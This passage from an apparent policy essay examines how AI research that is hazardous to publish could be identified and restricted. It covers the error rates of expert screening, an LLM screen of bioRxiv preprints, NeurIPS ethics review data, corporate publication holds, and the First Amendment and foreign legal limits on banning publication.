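If no definition works, a legislature could require authors to submit papers to experts, who would decide which ones are hazardous. The workload would be large even for a single conference. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

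If 200 of 20,000 papers (1%) were hazardous, reviewers who caught 90% of the hazardous papers and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 180 hazardous papers and 990 harmless ones. Only about 15% of the 1,170 flagged papers would be hazardous, and 20 hazardous papers would get through.

In general, if p is the share of papers that are hazardous, s the share of those that reviewers catch, and f the share of harmless papers that they wrongly flag, the fraction of flags that are right is

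ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The result depends heavily on p. If 0.1% of papers are hazardous, as in the earlier example with 100,000 papers, fewer than 2% of the flags are right. For half the flags to be right, the reviewers could wrongly flag at most 0.9% of harmless papers in the first case and 0.09% in the second. Nobody knows p for machine learning, partly because people disagree about what counts as hazardous. The 90% is also optimistic, given the results for the method papers in the table.

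The flags could still be useful for choosing which papers to review again. Suppose a second panel with the same error rates independently reviews the 1,170 papers. It flags 162 of the hazardous papers again and about 50 of the harmless ones, so about three-quarters of the remaining flags are right. It also misses 18 hazardous papers that the first panel caught. But the panels would probably not be independent, because a paper that looks alarming to one expert tends to look alarming to another.

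It would be unfair to punish an author or block a paper for long based on the first flag alone, because the author would be innocent about five times out of six. The duty to submit would also have to cover all 20,000 papers, because nobody can tell which are hazardous without reading them. If two experts read each flagged paper and each expert reads four or five papers, the second look alone would need around 520 experts for one conference.

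A drafter can make reviewers' flags more reliable by filtering the papers first. If a filter reduces the 20,000 papers to 1,000 and keeps half of the hazardous ones, the same reviewers would flag 90 hazardous papers and 45 harmless ones. Two-thirds of the flags would be correct, but the process would miss more than half of the hazardous papers. The other 19,000 papers could be published without waiting for review. However, the filter needs something to search for, such as the name of a pathogen.

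### Screening 52,713 biology preprints

Biology has such names, and *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how well they work. The study collected 52,713 preprints posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists share papers before peer review, and used only their titles and abstracts.

They first ran a plain word search for the names of dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms. They took the words from the 2024 US policy on dual-use research and from the list of the Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological weapons. The search kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5% of those searched.

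In the second step, the language model GPT-4.1 scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. Nine describe dual-use research, such as making a pathogen infect new hosts. Three concern pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and Sharma and colleagues devised the other five to pick up overly detailed instructions. The model scored each preprint three times, with the categories in a different order each time, and a preprint counted as flagged if its average on any criterion was at least 3.

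The model flagged 232 of the 1,000. If the 1,000 are typical of the 2,361, it would have flagged about 550 of them, or roughly 1% of all the preprints. Human experts could read that many. The word search, which cost almost nothing to run, had already removed more than 95% of the preprints.

A flag does not establish that a paper is hazardous. One flagged preprint studied how a bat coronavirus might spill over into people, which is ordinary public health research. Sharma and colleagues say they do not consider the flagged preprints dangerous. No experts checked the flags on a large scale, so the share that are correct is unknown. The number of relevant preprints that the word search missed is also unknown. Sharma and colleagues scored 500 random preprints that the search had discarded, and the average score was only 0.02, but a sample of 500 could easily contain none of the few papers that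 matter.

The scores were also unstable. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between repeated ratings. It equals 1 when they match perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before they rely on ratings, and 0.67 for exploratory work. Across three runs, GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 on eight of the 17 criteria and 0.80 on none. These figures measure only the model's agreement with itself. When a second model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the preprints from the word search, its average score was about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. Several criteria also have different names in different tables of the study, so it is hard to tell which definition each reliability figure belongs to.

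The word search relied on named agents, so it took little effort and anyone could repeat it exactly. The judgement about danger was unreliable, even though biologists have discussed these categories for twenty years. A similar search in machine learning could look for "exploit" or "voice cloning". To find general methods, it would have to look for words like "optimizer" and "attention", which would keep a large part of the literature and leave nearly all the filtering to the judgement about danger.

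### Case-by-case judgement at conferences

Machine learning researchers have mostly relied on judgement rather than binding definitions. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. Researchers should report a paper's contribution, its possible consequences and the compute it used, and should make it normal to discuss consequences. Research leaders should review consequences earlier in a project and praise people who point out problems. Conferences should consider how well authors have thought about consequences, and should send risky papers to a separate panel that could suggest changes, such as redacting a section or restricting the code to vetted people.

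The separate panel would read papers that somebody has flagged as a significant risk, but Partnership on AI admits that the field has no consensus on what counts as one. It lists some factors that might raise the risk level, including techniques that make an activity "vastly more scalable", research that enables impersonation, and research that "radically departs from common ML architectures". The last factor would have immediately picked out the transformer, which none of the six triggers did. An outsider could apply it by reading the paper, but it would also pick out every failed attempt at a new architecture.

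The guidance does not try to predict the consequences of a new optimizer. A footnote explains that a new gradient descent technique is so far from any application that its possible consequences are "combinatorially many". Partnership on AI also warns that authors may play down their contribution if a larger one brings more scrutiny, and it tells reviewers not to judge a paper only by the risks its authors admit to. A law that relied on authors' own descriptions would have the same problem, with more at stake.

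In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to write a statement on the broader impact of their work and piloted an ethics review. It introduced a checklist in 2021. In the 2022 checklist, NeurIPS asked authors to point out any direct path to a negative application, but did not require them to mention that a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks could speed up the training of deepfake generators. Under that guidance, the inventors of the optimizers Adam and Muon could have left the question blank.

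The NeurIPS ethics review starts when a reviewer ticks a box to flag a paper. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions that year. For 97% of the flagged papers, only one reviewer had ticked the box. In an experiment the same year, two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

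Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the reviewers were not flagging papers at random. Still, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a one in eight chance of being flagged by the other. Either reviewers missed most of the papers that had a problem, or most of their flags were mistaken. We cannot tell which from the overlap, but either would be unacceptable in a rule with penalties.

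Specialists disagreed too. NeurIPS assigned two ethics reviewers to each flagged paper. Among papers that received both reviews, the two reviewers agreed that there was an issue in about 39% of cases, agreed that there was none in about 35%, and disagreed in the remaining 26%. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked something about them, such as badly presented results.

The organisers also found papers that nobody had flagged by searching submissions for withdrawn datasets and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) describes the same practice a year later. That year, 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track had no apparent ethical issue, and reviewers had flagged more than 112 without giving a reason. Searching for named subjects was again the easiest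 part of the process to repeat.

Most of these flags concerned matters such as bias, consent, privacy and copyright. NeurIPS reported that in 2023 reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions, and that 76 of the 395 flagged main-track papers raised concerns about inappropriate applications or impact. So the figures are better evidence of how consistently people apply a loose category than of how well they recognise a dangerous method.

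The mistakes did little damage because the consequences were mild. Bengio and colleagues wanted the reviews to educate authors rather than police them. Reviewers usually asked for a discussion or better documentation. In 2021 the conference attached ethical conditions to eight papers, all of which it eventually accepted, and rejected one paper on ethical grounds.

The rules are now somewhat firmer. NeurIPS (2026) refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. It may reject a paper that violates its code or revoke its published status. An outsider could apply the weapons clause fairly well by reading a paper, though the toxic-molecule study, which NeurIPS lists as its reading on dual use, would pass because its primary goal was to warn. Outsiders can't easily check how reviewers apply the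 other rules, because NeurIPS (2026) does not publicly label flagged papers and lets authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of accepted papers.

FAccT, a smaller conference on fairness and accountability in computing, also gives its reviewers a box to tick, but its programme chairs confirm each concern before they bring in further reviewers (FAccT, 2026). This is a sensible response to the number of false flags. However, neither conference can stop a paper from becoming public. NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint during review, so a rejected paper may already be online.

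### Review inside a company

Companies can stop a paper because their employees need permission to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Under the new rules, the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher from the report: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

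Google DeepMind's trigger, strategic value, would probably have applied to the transformer. It works better on general methods than any of the public rules because it is much easier to judge whether a competitor would want a method now than to predict what harm it might do in ten years. A company's own engineers can usually tell whether a competitor would want it.

Outsiders could not apply this trigger because it depends on the company's plans and on what it believes its competitors already know. It also covers work that has nothing to do with safety. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work in which Google's own models did worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A safety regulator would want both published. The account comes from unnamed scientists, so it is better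 evidence that the rules exist than of how often they stop a paper.

Other companies have given safety as their reason. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 statement that it rarely published capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. They propose that laboratories set up review boards of safety and security staff, who would use a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before each release. A laboratory could also store a withheld finding in a private, time-stamped archive, so its authors could later prove they had it first and would have less reason to rush into print. The board would still need to decide which findings are risky, and its members would work for the company that profits from secrecy.

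A company can say it is withholding a system to protect the public when it is really protecting its intellectual property. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, calls this the pretext problem, and Partnership on AI lists it among the ways a release policy can go wrong. Crootof suggests that companies explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that other people can criticise a bad reason. This works reasonably well for a model like GPT-2, which she was writing about, because a company can show samples of its output without releasing the weights.

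Announcing a result while withholding the method works less well for training methods. A laboratory that announces a new optimizer twice as good as Muon tells its competitors that such an optimizer exists, which may be the most useful thing they could learn. If it announces nothing, outsiders can't tell whether there was a method at all, or whether the laboratory withheld it for safety or for profit.

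## Legal limits on forbidding publication

Google DeepMind can hold back a paper because it employs the people who wrote it. A government that wants to stop other people from publishing needs a law, and in the United States an author can ask a court to strike that law down. The First Amendment bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts apply it to scientific writing. If a rule covers too much harmless work, a court might therefore strike down the whole rule, which would then no longer restrict dangerous papers either.

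### How a broad rule fails in court

If Congress made it a crime to publish without a licence any research that "significantly advances AI capabilities", the inventors of the Muon optimizer could challenge the law in three ways.

Opponents of a ban on publishing research could call it a **prior restraint**, meaning a government order or licensing rule that stops people from saying something, rather than punishing them afterward. American courts presume that prior restraints are unlawful. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed a narrow exception for cases such as a newspaper printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices would have allowed such an order only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

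Muon's inventors could also argue that the law is vague. A law is vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if officials can apply it however they like. Researchers still disagree about how much Muon helps, so its inventors could not know whether their advance counted as "significant".

The last argument is **overbreadth**, which means that a law forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech that the government may restrict. Courts let people raise this argument on behalf of others, even if a narrower law could have forbidden their own speech. So someone who wrote a dangerous paper could defeat the statute by pointing to harmless papers that it also forbids. A rule like the one in the earlier invented example, which covered dozens of harmless papers for each dangerous one, would be very vulnerable to this argument.

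Congress could drop the licence and punish authors only after they publish. This would avoid most of the prior restraint problem, but the law would be just as vague and overbroad.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 the managing editor of *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked it to check the technical details. Officials decided that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

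In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb, first with a temporary order on 9 March and then, on 26 March, with an order meant to last until a full trial. Judge Robert Warren found ideas in the article that he could not find in public writing, and he thought they could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry. His argument was about speed, much like the argument for restricting optimizers, and it worked here because everybody knew that the faster work would lead to a hydrogen bomb.

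Warren also relied on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, somebody could correct the mistake later, but wrongly allowing it to publish might contribute to nuclear war. Scher and colleagues' argument for restricting AI research has the same form.

The judge also rejected the magazine's arguments that the law was vague and overbroad, but only "as applied to this case". An article on the design of a hydrogen bomb is at the centre of the legal definition of Restricted Data. The judge did not have to decide about a textbook on nuclear power, which the definition also covers if read literally.

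The judge was uncomfortable with the result. Before issuing the order, he offered to send the dispute to five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two people from the media, but the parties did not settle.

No higher court reviewed his reasoning. While the appeal was pending, another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter that disclosed similar information, and the government dropped the case. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 1 October, consists of little more than the word "dismissed". According to Parker's *United States v. Progressive Inc* (2009), *The Progressive* printed the article in November. Parker says the opinion still provides precedent for decisions on classification, but other judges are free to ignore it. The injunction had held for about six months, and it failed because it bound only the magazine, not the others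 who had worked out the secret.

### Encryption source code

The cryptography cases are closer to machine learning because they concerned general methods that their authors had written as programs. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it as a mathematical paper, as source code, or as instructions in English. The department said he needed one for all three. In 1995, after he sued, the department dropped the requirement for the paper.

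Four years later, a panel of three appeal judges ruled for him by two to one. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) found that the export rules were an unlawful prior restraint for three reasons together:

- Scientists needed a licence before they could publish.
- Officials could refuse one whenever they thought an export inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which the judges considered little better than no limit at all.
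- The procedure had poor safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide, but the clock stopped if they referred an application to the President, and no court could review the final decision.

The Court of Appeals protected encryption software only in source code form and "as employed by those in the field of cryptography". Judge Betty Fletcher compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations, in a passage quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, but she did not say that all software is speech.

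Still, the ruling alarmed the government. The Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) points out that the judges also refused to separate the controls on source code from those on other encryption products. If the decision had stood, it would have ended controls on commercial software as well, because one provision restricted scientific publishing too much.

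People often cite Bernstein's case to show that "code is speech", but the appeal ruling binds no court. In September 1999, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case, and the court withdrew that ruling (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial judge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she ruled in 2003 that Bernstein no longer had standing, the legal right to bring the claim.

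The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, and that ruling binds the federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing such code but might need a licence for the electronic version. The court reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score that most people can't read.

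Junger did not win the right to ignore export controls, though, because the judges did not decide whether the original or the loosened regulations were lawful. They sent the case back for a fresh look at the loosened version. They said that courts should consider what a program does when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it, and that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would actually reduce them.

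Courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does. In 2001 a federal appeal court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but it upheld an order against posting the program online. Other judges have upheld restrictions on files for printing guns and allowed the prosecution of an engineer for exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. In each case, a rule could identify the software by its function. A rule that identified optimizers by their function, which is to train models, would cover most machine learning code.

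### Classifying AI research

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies these cases to AI. Alex Mark worked with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher works at MIRI, which drafted the treaty article on restricted research. Both favour strong controls, so their warnings about the legal obstacles deserve some weight.

Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, teach and discuss them. An ordinary paper describing an algorithm, such as the Muon optimizer, is certainly protected whether or not software counts as speech, because the paper consists of English and equations. Published code is easier to restrict, because a court would also consider what the code does. Mark and Scher suggest that research in a company might get less protection than research at a university. That seems doubtful for a published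 paper, since the weaker protection for commercial speech mostly applies to advertising.

Mark and Scher think that model weights are probably not protected by the First Amendment, because people don't discuss the individual numbers, and the numbers instruct a machine instead of informing a person. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs directly, and say that the Ninth Circuit denied it protection. But Bernstein's case was about source code, so the court didn't need to decide whether object code was protected, and its opinion is no longer precedent. Researchers also exchange weights to check and modify one another's models. A court that accepted Junger's comparison of code to a musical score might consider this exchange a way of communicating results, although people can't read weights even with training. Weights are probably easier to restrict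 than papers, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

Scholars disagree more openly about the text that models write. Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. Eugene Volokh points out that readers as well as writers have rights, and that the Supreme Court has protected even foreign propaganda for the sake of Americans who want to read it. Mark and Scher take a middle position, treating the output as the speech of the person using the model. If Volokh is right, a ban on open weights might also interfere with readers' rights by cutting off a source of text they want.

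**Classification as a prior restraint.** The government could declare certain AI research secret even if private citizens had done it, as the "born secret" doctrine does for nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing this against publication would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage. They concede that nobody had demonstrated destruction by AI when they wrote. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would give government lawyers better evidence that models can do harm, but it would not help them much against an optimizer paper, whose authors could argue that any damage depended on many later decisions by other people.

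Mark and Scher add that a secrecy label is not a restraint until the government asks a court to enforce it. This is too generous to the government. The Ninth Circuit's judges worried that people censor themselves when an official has power over their speech, even if the official never uses it. A student who could go to prison for publishing a classified method probably won't publish it, even if prosecutors would never have brought charges.

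A restriction on a subject, such as training methods, would usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A rule on optimizers and architectures would be hard to justify under this test because it covers both too much and too little. It would apply to the developers of Tucano, a Portuguese model, if they published an improvement, but not to better training data, which contributed more in Patel and Han's experiments.

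Of the cases Mark and Scher discuss, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) helps the government most. An American group wanted to teach peaceful ways of resolving conflict to two organisations that the government had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld a law against such help without requiring proof that either organisation was planning an imminent attack. Courts will therefore sometimes accept a future harm as enough reason to restrict speech. But that law applied to help for organisations on an official list, whereas someone who publishes an optimizer is writing for the general public. Americans also remained free to write about the listed organisations independently.

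Mark and Scher also ask whether an agency could run such a system, and point to the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. In that Act, Congress defined a subject to be kept secret, put an agency in charge of it and provided for declassification. Congress would have to pass a new law for AI, because the Supreme Court now expects clear authorisation for rules of great economic importance and no longer defers to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

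The Act is much weaker evidence that courts would accept secrecy for AI research. The government has rarely enforced it against private authors, and *The Progressive* is the only case that dealt directly with the born secret doctrine. Prosecutors often avoid trials over leaks of any kind because proving the case may reveal more of the secret.

Slow rulemaking is another difficulty. A significant new regulation can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in a final review. That adds up to seven or eight months, not counting the time to write it. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, it would roughly halve over those months.

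Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from most of these steps. The agency could then keep its definitions current, but researchers would lose the chance to object before a bad definition took effect. Without a comment period, the Commerce Department might have put its 2015 draft on intrusion software into force.

A licence for releasing models would be easier to defend, in their view. Courts could uphold it as an administrative restraint if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government had to justify any refusal. Lawmakers could provide the last three safeguards for research papers too, but clear standards would be hard to write. Treaty wording such as "materially advance toward ASI", in Article VIII, would not be clear enough.

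### Money, contracts, patents and crimes

The government has other ways to restrict publication, all of which avoid a general ban.

The government can attach conditions to research funding because researchers can refuse the money. The 2026 policy on dangerous biology uses this power, and its broad wording is easier to defend in court than it would be in a criminal law. In 1991 the Supreme Court allowed the government to restrict what doctors said about abortion in family planning projects that it paid for. But in 2013 the Court stopped the government from requiring AIDS charities to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the funded work. A machine learning grant could probably require review before publication, but that condition would not bind a company spending its own money. A President who wanted to require review for unclassified research would also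 have to depart from NSDD-189, the 1985 policy on open publication.

Contracts and security clearances can restrict very broad categories of writing, because people agree to them in advance. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit his writing for review but published a book on Vietnam without doing so. In 1980 the Supreme Court made him give up his earnings from it, although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. The government could ask for similar promises from engineers who work on its own AI projects, but a student who has never signed one would not have to submit a manuscript for review.

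**Patent secrecy orders** restrict inventors who apply for patents. Mark and Scher trace the power to issue them to a 1917 law. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

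Patent secrecy orders don't require a definition of dangerous research, because an official reads each application individually, but officials still make mistakes. In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received a secrecy order on an encryption device, and the government lifted it within weeks after he protested. The system misses anyone who doesn't want a patent, such as Muon's inventors, who posted their method online. Pure algorithms are also hard to patent in the United States.

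**Bans on criminal instruction** apply to everyone, but they depend on the author's intent or knowledge. A 1999 federal law forbids teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that a particular student intends to use it for one. The law doesn't cover ordinary chemistry teaching. Courts have accepted civil claims on similar grounds. In 1997 an appeal court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it had meant to help murderers.

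Congress could extend the 1999 law to cover working exploits without much constitutional risk. The extended law would not apply to an author who was merely careless, and it would provide no grounds for a case against the inventors of an optimizer.

The state-of-mind requirement protects authors only if judges apply it strictly. The Atomic Energy Act also covers people with "reason to believe" that nuclear information will be used to injure the United States. Zhang and Henderson point out that Judge Warren seemed to infer this reason to believe from the danger of the article itself. On that reading, an AI company that had publicly warned about nuclear risks from its models would struggle to claim ignorance, so the law would punish the companies that were most open about those risks.

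### Europe, Britain and China

Some EU countries, including Germany and Denmark, ban advance censorship in their constitutions, and the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression in every EU country. Under the Convention, a restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and it must have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee its effect. These requirements serve much of the same purpose as the American rules on vagueness and overbreadth. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also explicitly protects scientific research.

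In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights considered British orders that had stopped newspapers from printing material from *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoir. It accepted the orders for the period before the book was published in the United States, but not afterwards, because the material was no longer secret. A European ban on publishing an optimizer could fail in the same way once a laboratory elsewhere posted the method.

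The United Kingdom also follows the Convention, but its courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. They can only declare that an Act conflicts with human rights and leave Parliament to respond. In the Export Control Act 2002, Parliament barred ministers from using export orders to restrict scientific communication or publication unless the interference is necessary.

China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech and of scientific research, but Chinese courts don't overturn laws for violating those guarantees. The country's secrecy law also lists science and technology among the subjects that officials can classify. The ministries can therefore reverse the October 2026 draft's exclusion for published work. A researcher who found the large-model entry too broad could write to the ministries until 15 November, but could not later ask a judge to strike it down as unconstitutional.
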